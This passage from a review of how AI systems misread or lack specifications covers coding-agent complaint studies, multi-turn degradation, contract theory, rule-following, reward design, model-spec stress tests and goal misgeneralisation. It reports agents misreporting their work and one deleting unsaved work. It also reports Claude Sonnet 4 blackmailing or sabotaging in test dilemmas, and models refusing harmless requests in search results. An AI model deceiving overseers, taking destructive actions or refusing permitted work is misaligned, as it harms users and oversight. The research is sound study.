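Leaving out what an answer must contain can affect what a model decides, as well as how it presents the decision. In *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra problems such as scheduling a meeting or choosing an apartment, in which it had to decide whether to act, ask a question or propose relaxing a constraint. Astra made the right decision in all 720 cases that called for relaxing a constraint, but an automatic checker rejected every answer because it lacked an entry that the instructions had not consistently requested. On a separate set of paired problems, spelling out the required response raised the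 share of pairs with both decisions right from 76.67% to 98.33%.

### What developers complain about in practice

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied requirements that mattered enough for a real developer to object when an agent missed them. They collected 20,574 sessions from 1,639 software projects in which people worked with coding agents, AI systems that edit files and run commands. GPT-5.4 searched the logs for episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or pushed back. A second pass discarded almost half of the episodes it found as unsupported, which left 16,118. Human experts judged 93% of a sample to be genuine.

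The researchers distinguish instructions, which developers explicitly give, from intentions, which are what developers want. One agent broke an instruction by expanding a minimal change to a single database column into a full migration procedure. Another misread an intention when it took a request for pagination to mean a page that scrolls endlessly, but the developer wanted separate pages.

Agents violated an explicit constraint in 38.33% of the episodes and misread the developer's intent in 26.95% (an episode could count as both). GPT-5.4 also assigned the causes, attributing 44.10% of the misreadings to an ambiguous or incomplete request. Across all episodes, it attributed 15.36% to such requests and 36.49% to a failure to follow a clear instruction.

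These figures don't necessarily mean that agents have more trouble with stated requirements than with unstated ones, because complaints don't reflect all failures equally. Developers will probably notice when an agent breaks a rule they wrote, but they may not notice when the program mishandles an unusual case they never thought about. They also fix some mistakes themselves without telling the agent. The logs don't record how many requirements the agents met, so they can't be used to calculate how often an agent fails on either kind.

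The causes of these episodes are less certain than the complaints about them. Two human experts chose the same cause 65% of the time, and GPT-5.4 matched their agreed answer 72% of the time. The model could not determine a cause for 26.85% of the episodes. The label "instruction-following failure" also covered whatever the more specific causes did not explain, so it doesn't show whether an agent misunderstood a rule or disregarded it.

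In 90.50% of the episodes, the only harm was wasted effort and lost trust for the developer. Another 8.44% involved damage that was easy to reverse, such as a broken build. Only 11 episodes led to damage that was hard to undo. In one of them, an agent rewrote a project's history and deleted unsaved work. The logs included a resolution for only 9.33% of the episodes, and in 91.49% of those the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected. Developers were watching these agents, so the same mistakes could do more harm if an agent worked overnight with nobody reading its output.

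Agents also misreported their own work in 22.58% of the episodes, usually by claiming success too early. In over a quarter of these, the agent had broken an explicit constraint, sometimes while claiming to have met it. The rate of complaints per user message fell between February 2025 and April 2026, but broken constraints and inaccurate reports made up a growing share of the remaining complaints. The mix of tools and models changed over the same period, so the decline can't be credited to better models alone.

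### When requirements arrive piece by piece

People often start with a rough request and correct it as they go, which works because they keep adding to their common ground. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested how models cope with this. The study split 600 complete instructions into pieces, covering six kinds of task, including programming, arithmetic and summarising documents. A language model playing the user revealed at most one piece per message. Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, average performance was 39% lower than when the models received the complete instruction at once.

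One of the arithmetic problems asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. The answer is five hours, because he gains only 12 an hour. In the split version, the detail about melting comes last. A model that has already answered "three hours" must abandon that answer, but the models in the study often relied too heavily on what they had written before. They also answered too early, filled in missing details with assumptions and lost track of information from the middle of the conversation.

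The split wording itself did little harm. When the models received all the pieces together as a list, they kept 95.1% of their original performance. Laban and colleagues ran every task ten times per model. When the pieces came separately, scores near the top of the range fell by only 16% on average, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points out of 100. Two pieces were enough to cause the problem in GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the two models tested for this.

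The simulation could overstate or understate the effect in ordinary use. Real users rarely ration information so strictly, but the simulated users never gave up or changed their minds, and by the end they had supplied everything the model needed. The tasks all had answers that could be scored, so the experiment does not cover creative writing.

Newer models still lose performance. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with five models. The two newest, GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, lost 13.7 and 16.4 points out of 100, while GPT-4o lost 19.3. They limited outputs to 1,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), and this limit may have affected models that write at length before answering. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found that the quality of ten models' answers to factual questions fell by 17% in relative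 terms, even when the models didn't have to search for documents.

Li, Li and colleagues also tested whether the models' own earlier replies caused the failures, by replaying conversations with each of those replies replaced by the word "Acknowledged". On tasks with a right or wrong answer, this fixed 50.9% of the failed conversations but made 14.7% of the successful ones fail. Average performance improved by only 2.7 points, and one model, DeepSeek V3.2, did much worse. A model's earlier replies evidently contain useful work as well as bad guesses, and deleting all of them removes both.

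Repeating the user's words helps somewhat. In Laban and colleagues' tests on four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93.0 with complete instructions and 59.1 with split ones. Restating all the earlier pieces in every message raised the split-instruction score to 65.3. Training can do more, at least for small models. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports that teaching Llama 3.1 8B to hold back its answer until the end raised its accuracy on split tasks from 44.7% to 71.7%.

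Laban and colleagues advise users to gather everything they have said into one message and start a new conversation with it. An employee who first mentions her baby in the fourth message, after the assistant has proposed three itineraries, would probably do better to start again and mention the baby in the first message.

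## Why can a developer not write everything down?

A developer who learns that the travel assistant ignores babies can add a sentence about babies to the prompt. Models handle long prompts less reliably than short ones, but even if a model followed every line equally well, the developer would never finish adding such sentences. Economists have explained why by studying contracts, and philosophers by studying rules. AI researchers have added that a reward reflects only the situations its designer had in mind.

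### What contracts leave out

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a developer to someone who hires a worker. In economic theory, the employer would ideally write a complete contingent contract, an enforceable agreement that fixes the worker's reward for every action in every possible state of the world. Real contracts fall well short of this. For example, a promise to pay $200 for 100 pounds of peas delivered next Tuesday leaves exceptions unstated. Neither party means the seller to deliver after a hurricane has wiped out the crop, or the buyer to pay for rotten peas.

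People writing a contract can't think of every contingency, and working out terms for the ones they can think of takes time and money. Some things that matter are hard to describe unambiguously, or a court could not verify them. The parties may also leave a gap on purpose because they expect to know more later, when they can renegotiate or let a court decide. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find that each of these reasons has a counterpart in reward design. A developer may overlook a case, decide that covering it isn't worth the engineering, have no technique for rewarding what matters, or plan to revise the reward later. They conclude that misspecified rewards are routine and largely unavoidable.

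The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought that anyone who tries to regulate the future is handicapped by "relative ignorance of fact" and "relative indeterminacy of aim." *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) applies this idea to AI. More foresight would have alerted the firm's developer to the baby, but the developer would still have had to decide what to do about the employee whose visa rules out a change of planes.

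Incomplete contracts still work because courts and social norms fill many of their gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a robot that earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. It learned the job in an empty room, and when a vase later appears in its path, it knocks the vase over. A worker whose contract also didn't mention vases would walk around it, because if she broke it she might have to pay for it, lose her job or reputation, or feel guilty. Her contract therefore has an implied term about vases, which both parties can roughly predict when they sign. The same norms also excuse her from finishing the job if her employer locks her out.

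Giving the robot a rule about vases would not be enough, because how much the vase matters depends on the situation. If the boxes hold equipment for trauma patients, nobody cares about the vase, unless the patients consider it sacred. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that a model would need to predict which actions the surrounding community would condemn in a given context, and count that condemnation against those actions.

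Predicting what people will condemn has become much easier since 2018, because language models are trained on an enormous amount of text about it. Getting a model to act on the prediction is a separate problem, since the travel assistant could predict the colleagues' disapproval and still book by fare alone.

Specifying the measurable parts of a job more precisely can even make things worse. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite work by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom on teachers' pay. Teachers paid by their pupils' test scores may neglect creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure, so a fixed salary can be better. A firm that can't measure travellers' comfort might likewise do better to reward savings less strongly.

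### Why a rule does not settle its own application

A text can also fail in cases it seems to cover. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined a pupil who has learned to write out a series by adding two. The pupil does this correctly up to 1000, then writes 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher objects, the pupil insists he is going on in the same way. The teacher can explain what "the same way" means, but the pupil could misunderstand the explanation too. Almost any behaviour fits a rule under some interpretation, and a second rule for interpreting the first has the same problem.

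Saul Kripke turned this into an arithmetical puzzle in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He defined a function called "quus", written here as ⊕:

x ⊕ y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x ⊕ y = 5, otherwise

Suppose a woman has only ever added numbers below 57. Asked for 68 + 57, she answers 125. A sceptic tells her that by "plus" she has always meant "quus", a function that matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5, so she should have answered 5 to be consistent. She can't refute him with her past sums, because 20 + 30 is 50 on either function. If she says that she was following a method of counting, he can reinterpret "counting" in the same way. It doesn't help to say that she was always disposed to answer 125, because people are also disposed to make mistakes, so what she would have said doesn't establish what she ought to say.

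The last objection also applies to models. A model's weights largely determine its answers, but this does not make those answers correct applications of the developer's rule. Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts on sums showed that odd exceptions also occur outside philosophy.

*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) describes a milder version of the puzzle. Two language models each proposed principles to explain the same set of human preferences. The two lists predicted further preferences about equally well, but one emphasised understanding the user's concerns and relationships, while the other favoured practical framing and inviting the user to say more. The researchers chose this pair because the lists were similarly accurate, so the example shows that such ties occur but not how common they are.

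Kripke answered that nothing about the woman considered in isolation makes it true that she means addition. Other people credit her with meaning it because her answers agree with theirs. If she started answering 5, they would correct her and eventually stop trusting her with sums. Wittgenstein had compared a rule to a signpost, which guides people only because they have a custom of following signposts. John McDowell and other critics think that Kripke misread Wittgenstein, and that someone trained in a practice usually follows its rules without interpreting them. On both accounts, a written rule depends on a shared practice.

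It is less clear what would count as a shared practice for a model. Pre-training gives it a huge record of human practice, including people's mistakes and the corrections they received, but nobody in that record is correcting the model. Post-training comes closer, since people or automatic graders respond to the model's own answers. But it covers only the cases the developer samples, and it usually ends before the model goes into use. An employee who complains about a booking corrects the model only within that conversation, unless the developer later trains the model on her complaint.

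The sceptic's argument therefore doesn't prove that developers can't teach rules. People and models still learn to add, from a great many examples and a lot of feedback. A model gets far fewer examples and much less feedback for a phrase such as "suitable flight", particularly if the firm uses it in its own way.

### What a reward reveals about the intention

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) proposes that a robot should treat its reward as evidence of what the designer wants. In the paper's example, an engineer called Alice builds a robot that should reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests her reward on maps that contain only dirt, grass and targets. The robot later encounters lava, which Alice never considered. If it follows her reward exactly as written, it may drive straight into the lava.

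The method begins with how Alice came to write the reward. A route's score is a weighted sum of its features, such as the number of grass squares it crosses. Let *s* be the weights Alice states, *t* the weights that express what she truly wants, and *M* the world she has in mind. In simplified notation, the paper assumes that

P(*s* | *t*, *M*) ∝ exp(β × E[*t* · φ])

Here φ lists the features of a route, and E is the average over the routes the robot would take in *M* if it followed *s*. So Alice is more likely to write a reward if it leads to behaviour she would truly value in the world she has in mind. The number β measures how good she is at designing rewards. When β is zero, she chooses a reward at random.

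Bayes' rule then turns this around, to give the probability of each possible intention once the robot has seen the stated reward:

P(*t* | *s*, *M*) ∝ P(*t*) × exp(β × *t* · φₛ) / Z(*t*)

P(*t*) is what the robot believed beforehand, and φₛ is the average list of features that the stated reward produces in *M*. Z(*t*) sums the same exponential over all the rewards Alice could have written. Dividing by Z(*t*) prevents an intention from looking likely merely because it gives every route a high score.

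No route in Alice's world crosses lava, so the lava entry in φₛ is zero whatever reward she writes. Her reward therefore fits an intention that gives lava a weight of 0 just as well as an otherwise identical one that gives it −10. The robot has learned that she dislikes grass, but its beliefs about lava have not changed.

The robot still has to choose a route. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a route across one square of lava scores 10 before any penalty for lava, and a detour scores 8. If the robot assigns a 10% chance to a 10-point penalty and a 90% chance to no penalty, the direct route scores 9 on average, so a robot that compared averages would cross the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot compare the worst plausible outcomes. The direct route could score 0, whereas the detour scores 8 either way, so the robot takes the detour.

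In the simulations, the training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. Robots using the method avoided lava better than literal robots, even when they had no lava detector and only 50 raw sensor readings for each square. The task was much harder when the robot first classified every square as dirt, grass or target, because it could then mistake lava for a target.

A robot this cautious would also avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as a pot of gold. The experiments used simulated designers who made one simple kind of error. The method works only if the candidate rewards the robot considers include something close to the true one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest having the robot ask the designer about whatever remains uncertain. They also compare their method to Grice's account of conversation, because the robot interprets the reward in context, as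 a listener interprets a remark.

For the travel assistant, this would mean recognising that a reward for savings, written with solo business trips in mind, gives no guidance on travelling with a baby. But people who write prompts rarely specify which trips they have in mind. The assistant would also have to recognise the baby as something new, rather than fit it into a familiar category such as hand luggage.

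*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) likewise starts from the premise that the true reward is too complex to write down exactly. Even when a developer can write down the trade-off, training the model on it directly may not be the best way to achieve it. In *Misaligned by Design* (2025), Autor, Caplin and colleagues studied image classifiers, including one that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. They supposed that missing a case is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. Training the classifier with that weighting gave worse results, by the same 99-to-1 standard, than training it without the weighting and adjusting its predictions afterwards. Autor and colleagues explain that the weighting pushes all predictions towards pneumonia, so the classifier gains less from learning to tell the X-rays apart. The result concerns classifiers and may not carry over to language models.

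### The rulebooks now in use

Developers of general assistants also write long documents about how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. It covers conflicting instructions, limits on what models may do, and defaults for things like honesty and style, according to *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026). *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on a 2025 version, describes a five-level chain of command with specific rules attached.

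The chain of command determines whose instruction takes priority, so it helps in an unforeseen case only if somebody has given a relevant instruction. The 2025 version also had worked examples and broader principles, such as respecting "the letter and spirit of instructions" as a conscientious employee would. OpenAI adds to the document as it discovers cases that need specifying, much as the parties to a contract plan to renegotiate it. The update of 18 August 2026, described in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), clarified how assistants should relate to teenagers and handle false premises, and added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits.

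Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) relies more on explanation. The January version is over 35,000 tokens long, more than ten times the length of the published system prompt for Claude Opus 4.5 (Willison, *Claude's new constitution*, 2026). It has a short list of absolute prohibitions, called hard constraints, for cases such as helping to build weapons capable of mass casualties, where Anthropic considers a predictable refusal worth the occasional wrong answer. The rest mostly describes what Claude should care about and why. When announcing the document, Anthropic wrote that explaining its intentions and reasons should make training more likely to produce good values. Where the text is unclear, Anthropic asks Claude to choose the interpretation that makes the document most coherent.

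Judges do something similar. Caputo describes a judge who finds that several rules fit the earlier cases equally well. She chooses among them by considering justice, policy or principle, then publishes her reasons. Those reasons help later judges decide what her ruling covers.

The reason for a rule can show which differences between cases matter. Suppose the firm tells its assistant, "No overnight connections, because people have to be fit for work the next morning." The assistant can infer that a flight at four in the morning is probably a bad choice too. If the reason for the same rule were that the firm's insurance excludes nights in transit, the early flight would be fine. But a reason is also text, and Wittgenstein's pupil could misapply it as easily as he misapplied "add two".

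### Testing a rulebook

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for places where rulebooks give models too little guidance. They took 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, drew 150,000 random pairs, and had language models write requests that set the values in each pair against each other. One request was for a paragraph, with no caveats, promising a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its IT costs.

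Twelve models from four companies answered the requests. Another model rated each answer from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favoured each of the two values. The researchers measured disagreement on each request by the spread of these ratings, using whichever value divided the models more. Of about 300,000 distinct requests, more than 70,000 produced substantial disagreement across most of the models.

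Models from different companies may disagree because their developers want different things. Zhang and colleagues therefore also examined five OpenAI models that were all supposed to follow the Model Spec. Three other models (Claude 4 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) judged each answer against the Spec. An answer failed if the majority rated it non-compliant or ambiguous.

| 1,000 requests sampled from | All five models passed | All five models failed |
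|---|---|---|
| All requests | 76.1% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among OpenAI's models | 17.9% | 5.1% |

When five different answers to a request all fail, the Spec itself may be at fault. For some requests, its instruction to assume the user's best intentions conflicted with its safety rules, so both helping and refusing broke a principle. Every answer failed for only a small minority of requests. Even in the group with the most disagreement among OpenAI's models, at least one answer passed for about 90% of requests. High disagreement therefore helps identify passages to check, but it doesn't prove that they contradict each other.

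Sometimes the models disagreed, but the judges rated every answer compliant with the Spec. For example, when a user in danger asked how to build a weapon for self-defence, all five models refused to explain how to make a gun, but only some suggested other ways to stay safe. The Spec ruled out the worst answer but didn't specify which of the others was best.

Agreement among models can also mislead. All five models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues consider this a violation, because the Spec told models to present perspectives from across the spectrum of opinion and included a similar example about a tobacco company. But one could defend the refusal by citing the Spec's commitment to factual accuracy. If models trained by one company count as a community with a shared practice, their agreement may not show whether they are following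 the rule.

Each pair of judges agreed in only 68 to 77% of cases. Their overall agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. In one case, a model declined a user's request to turn her great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust into Gen-Z slang. Gemini 2.5 Pro approved of the refusal because the Spec allows the model to push back as a conscientious employee would, while Claude 4 Sonnet objected because the Spec allows users to have their own material transformed. Zhang and colleagues checked such disagreements and attribute most of them to differences in interpretation, not careless reading.

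The requests were designed to be difficult, so none of these rates describe ordinary use. OpenAI has since revised the Spec, and in March 2026 it published its own tests of how well models follow it.

### Do reasons work better than rules?

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments at Anthropic on how a model behaves in situations its training didn't cover. Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas where it could blackmail an engineer, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The researchers think its safety training, which consisted mostly of ordinary conversations, didn't cover situations where it acted through software tools, so it relied on what pre-training had taught it about AIs, including from science fiction. A worker without instructions would rely on social norms instead. In one of the dilemmas, the model behaved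 worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

Researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant doing the right thing in similar dilemmas. This reduced the rate of bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new examples with added instructions to consider things like honesty and human oversight, and removed those instructions before training. In the new examples, the assistant still did the right thing but explained its values more often. Training on them reduced the rate to about 3%.

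A different set of examples, in which the assistant advised users about ethical dilemmas they faced, brought the rate down to about 1% with 3 million tokens. Examples resembling the test needed about 85 million. Since the advice did not resemble the test, the model had probably learned something more general than how to refuse blackmail. But when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit the constitution, the rate was 19%. The rewriting could have improved the answers in many ways besides giving better reasons, and none of these experiments compared reasons with a plain list of rules.

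In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) made that comparison using gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small open model from OpenAI. They wrote three constitutions with the same five rules, which included avoiding harm and being honest. One gave no reasons, another said that the rules applied because the constitution assigned them, and the third derived the other rules from one about supporting America. The models trained on them differed little in tests of misalignment and honesty. The researchers then rewarded the models for answering harmful requests disguised as mathematics problems. All three ended up about equally harmful and argued their way around the harm rule about equally often.

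The third model had evidently learned its reason, since it cited American interests when asked to explain its choices. But its reason for avoiding harm was that America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American AI. A model could apply that reason perfectly and still help with harm that would never damage America's reputation, so the experiment may be weak evidence about reasons that fit their rules better. Khursheed and colleagues also trained only one model on each constitution, and rewarding a model for breaking a rule is a different test from giving it a case the rule's author never considered. Kutasov and colleagues' advice experiment is closer to the second test, and the explanations may well have helped there.

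## How can a model fit its training data and still learn the wrong idea?

Examples are as open to interpretation as written rules, and the firm's London bookings fitted several rules at once. Philosophers of science call this the underdetermination of theory by data. The problem has an exact form in machine learning because training compares rules by a single number.

### Why the score cannot settle it

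Supervised training compares rules by their training loss, the average penalty for their errors:

L(*f*) = (1/*n*) × Σ ℓ(*f*(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ)

Here *f* is the rule the model follows, *x*ᵢ is one of the *n* training examples, *y*ᵢ is the right answer for that example, and ℓ is the penalty for answering *f*(*x*ᵢ) instead of *y*ᵢ. The rule affects the loss only through its outputs on those examples. If another rule *g* gives the same outputs on all of them, then L(*f*) = L(*g*), no matter how much the two rules' outputs differ on other inputs. Even a loss of zero doesn't distinguish the two rules, and more data help only if they include an example where the outputs differ.

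Suppose the travel firm trains a model to judge whether an itinerary is suitable. The firm has 1,000 past itineraries, of which reviewers accepted 500 and rejected 500. By coincidence, 495 of the accepted ones were direct flights and 495 of the rejected ones required changing planes. A model that accepts every direct flight and rejects everything else gets 990 right and scores 99% without having learned anything about comfort. The firm then opens an office in a city where half the good itineraries and half the bad ones are direct. There the same model scores 50%, no better than guessing. A model that judged comfort as the reviewers did would score 100% in both places.

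Only ten of the training itineraries distinguish the two rules. A large network can memorise those ten as exceptions, and "accept direct flights, apart from these ten cases" fits the training data as well as the intended rule does. Developers usually set some data aside to test the finished model, but this offers little protection if the test data come from the same office. A test of 100 London itineraries would contain, on average, only one on which the rules disagree.

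Something other than the loss must therefore determine which rule the model learns. Every learning method favours some rules over others when several fit the data, and researchers call this its inductive bias. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) relates this to the no-free-lunch theorem. Roughly, if any rule could have produced the data, all learning methods do equally well on average, so a method that is good at finding one sort of rule must be worse at finding others.

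### What decides between the rules

A toy calculation shows how the ease of learning a cue, its frequency and the order of training can matter. Suppose a very simple model adds up two cues, comfort and directness, each of which is +1 for "accept" or −1 for "reject". It starts with a weight of zero on both. The booking records have a field for the number of stops, whereas the model has to piece comfort together from departure times and airports, so suppose that directness enters the sum three times as strongly:

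score = *u* × comfort + *v* × 3 × directness

When both cues point to the right answer, each training step raises *v* three times as much as *u*, because a change in *v* has three times the effect on the score. The score multiplies *v* by three again, so directness contributes nine times as much as comfort. If the cues later conflict, the model follows directness, even though both cues were perfectly reliable in training.

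Training examples where comfort and directness conflict, and comfort gives the right answer, weaken the model's initial push towards directness. If they make up 1% of the data, they weaken it by only 2%, but at 25% they halve it. Their influence grows later in training, when they are the only examples the model still gets wrong, so a developer who stops training early is more likely to get a model that has learned the direct-flight rule.

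The order of the training data matters because, with the usual loss for yes-or-no questions, each example changes the model in proportion to the probability the model still assigns to the wrong answer. That probability starts at 50% and might fall to 1% if the firm first trains on old records that list only the number of stops. New records that also show comfort, where both cues point to the same answer, would then change the model only a fiftieth as much as they would have at the start.

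Large networks build their own features across many layers, so no formula this simple describes them, but researchers have long known that they pick up unintended cues. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos and colleagues (2020) used the term "shortcuts" for rules that do well on standard tests but fail when conditions change. In one of their examples, a small network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars in the training pictures were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network classified new pictures correctly as long as this held, but it had learned the positions, not the shapes, so it labeled a star in a moon's usual place as a moon.

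Chance also affects what a model learns. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2022), D'Amour and colleagues trained models that differed only in their random seed, a number that determines the initial weights, among other things. The models scored about equally well on ordinary test data, but their performance differed under new conditions, such as on eye photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data. A developer who trains one model can't tell from its ordinary test score how well it will perform under such conditions.

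### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues' coin experiment, the standard example of goal misgeneralisation, used a platform game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to run and jump past obstacles and monsters to reach a coin, the only source of reward. A program generates levels with varied layouts, but during training the coin was always at the far right. After training, the researchers placed it at random. The agent still handled the obstacles skilfully, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

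Getting the coin and getting to the end earned the same reward in every training level. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, note that Langosco's team could prevent the failure by moving the coin in 2% of the training levels. The team did not test percentages between 0 and 2.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues worked out what happens when fewer training levels have the coin away from the end. Reinforcement learning normally maximises the average reward over the training levels. Suppose each level is worth at most one point and a share α of the levels have the coin away from the end. An agent that always runs to the end loses at most α points on average. In practice, training stops when the agent's average score is within some margin ε of the best possible. If α is no larger than ε, an agent that ignores the coin meets that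 condition. This proves only that training could produce such an agent, because the theorem does not model the learner's inductive bias.

Their remedy is to train on the levels where the agent has most to gain. An agent's regret in a level is the best possible score minus its own:

regret = best possible score − agent's score

If the coin has moved and the agent misses it, the best possible score is 1 and the agent's score is 0, so the regret is 1. If a wall makes the coin unreachable, both scores are 0 and so is the regret. Training on high-regret levels therefore avoids wasting time on impossible ones, as training on the lowest-scoring levels would. An adversary within the training program keeps choosing levels with high regret, and the agent learns to reduce it. This is called minimax regret because the agent minimises the maximum regret the adversary can find. An ideal agent that can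 see the whole level has no regret on any level, so an agent within ε of that ideal has regret of at most ε on every level. Its score is then within ε of the best possible on any mix of levels, including those it meets after training.

The researchers tested the idea in three simulated mazes. In one, a mouse had to find cheese that was usually in the top left corner. In another, the cheese was usually on a dish. In the most complicated, the mouse collected keys to open chests. An agent trained where keys were scarce might keep hoarding them where chests were scarce. When training levels were chosen at random, agents in the corner and key mazes pursued the wrong goal until about 10% of the levels distinguished it from the intended one. In the dish maze, 1% was enough.

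Training on high-regret levels mostly did better. In the corner maze, every version of the method worked when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some worked with fewer. The best version also made small edits to high-regret levels to create similar ones. It worked in all three mazes at every share tested above zero, down to one level in 100,000, but it relied on a program that calculated the best possible score for each maze, which few real tasks have. When the researchers instead used the highest score the agent had achieved in a level, this version did worse in the key maze than training on random levels. The agent rarely got a high score there by luck, so the estimates of its regret were misleading.

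When the original data had no distinguishing levels, the method worked only if the edits could create some. It also needs a correct reward in the unusual cases it finds. The travel firm could simulate thousands of trips with babies, but if its reward counted only savings, the search would pick out trips where the assistant had failed to save enough money.

### Habits from separately built datasets

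A language model's post-training data has no single designer who could notice a pattern like the coin always being on the right. Developers combine many datasets, each meant to teach a behaviour such as writing code, refusing dangerous requests or correcting false claims. A dataset shows the model a behaviour but rarely where it should stop, and accidental features of the prompts can become cues for it. Murray and colleagues, whose tests of Claude Haiku 4.5's sums appeared at the start, call the resulting failures "chunky post-training". For example, when a user told Claude Opus 4.5 that they had accidentally locked their son in his room, the model could reply, "What an amusing little riddle!"

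The researchers built a program called SURF to search for such failures. It needs only a model's answers, so it also works on commercial models whose weights and training data are secret. The search starts with a written description of a failure, such as contradicting a user who is right, and a large set of prompt features taken from the training data of Tülu 3, the open model. In each round, a language model writes about 360 prompts that combine up to five features each. The model under test answers them, and a judge, also a language model, scores each answer from 0 to 100. A score above 70 is meant to indicate an unmistakable failure.

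SURF keeps the prompts with the highest scores and gives each feature a weight equal to the total score of the kept prompts that contain it. If "asks for a yes or no" occurs in two kept prompts, scoring 90 and 50, its weight is 140. A feature that occurs only in one kept prompt scoring 20 has a weight of 20, so the next round draws it a seventh as often. The researchers typically ran 15 searches in parallel for up to 20 rounds and took the top results. The table gives the percentage of the resulting 75 prompts on which each model failed.

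| Model | Refusing a harmless request | Contradicting a correct user | Analysis that ignores the user's needs | Unneeded code | Unneeded mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 | 52 | 12 | 28 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 39 | 91 | 15 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 | 9 | 39 | 32 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 100 | 23 | 63 | 0 | 4 |
| Gemini 3 | 13 | 12 | 88 | 12 | 8 |
| Grok 4.1 mini | 100 | 13 | 60 | 4 | 24 |
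| Tülu 3 | 97 | 85 | 100 | 47 | 13 |

The search discards prompts that the models handle well, so these figures don't measure how often the models fail in ordinary use. The 100% for Haiku means SURF could fill its list with harmless requests that Haiku refused. A low figure is harder to interpret, since the model may behave well or the search may have missed the prompts the model handles badly. Claude Opus 4.5 helped judge the answers, so its low figures for contradiction and refusal may be less reliable.

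To check whether the failures depended on exact wording, the researchers took the top 45 prompts from each of nine searches, reworded each prompt 20 times and sampled 100 answers to every version. Average failure rates were mostly in the tens of per cent, and rewording lowered them only slightly. In one of the odder patterns, Haiku rejected most correct sums of small numbers but often accepted those where the two numbers were equal or the first was twice the second.

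### Tracing a habit to its source

A second program, TURF, searches Tülu 3's published training data for the cause of a failure. First, a language model writes ten short descriptions of every training prompt and ten of every response, and TURF sorts the prompt descriptions into 25,000 groups. When Tülu 3 fails, a language model describes the response without being told what was wrong with it, and another picks the descriptions that best account for the failure. TURF then finds the 1,000 most similar response descriptions in the training data and counts how many of their prompts fall into each group. The likely trigger is the feature of the failing prompt whose group has the highest count.

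Tülu 3 answered a formally worded question about language by writing a program. TURF found similarly formal vocabulary in the prompts for 831 of the 1,000 matches. The word "elucidate" occurs about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85% of these uses come from one coding dataset. Tülu 3 had also learned to refuse all sorts of harmless questions about the iPhone 13. An ordinary keyword search explained why: the training data included a few refusals to give technical details of the phone, apparently to teach the model to protect confidential information.

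Cues like these can distort measurements of a model's ability. The researchers reformatted 1,500 logic questions to match the layout of some Tülu 3 training examples that call for very short answers. The reformatted questions did not ask for short answers, but Tülu 3's responses became 70% shorter on average and its accuracy fell by 14%. Qwen2-7B, which had different post-training, hardly changed.

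To test whether the matching data had caused the behaviour, the researchers also retrained models on altered datasets. One dataset of about 11,000 prompts teaches Tülu 3 to challenge false assumptions. Around 250 of them are questions like "When did James Watt invent the airplane?", which the model learns to answer by saying that he did not. Tülu 3 had also given this kind of answer in true cases, denying that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Either removing some of these questions or adding questions about true inventions, with straightforward answers, made such false denials rarer. In every version, the models still rejected more than 90% of the false claims. Leaving out the rest of the 11,000 prompts also reduced the false denials, so examples in one format can affect how a model responds to another.

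Tülu 3 often added "I hope it is correct" to its answers to two-part mathematics problems, a pattern that appeared in over 100,000 of its training examples. In another experiment, the researchers deleted the phrase from the data, and the retrained model never used it.

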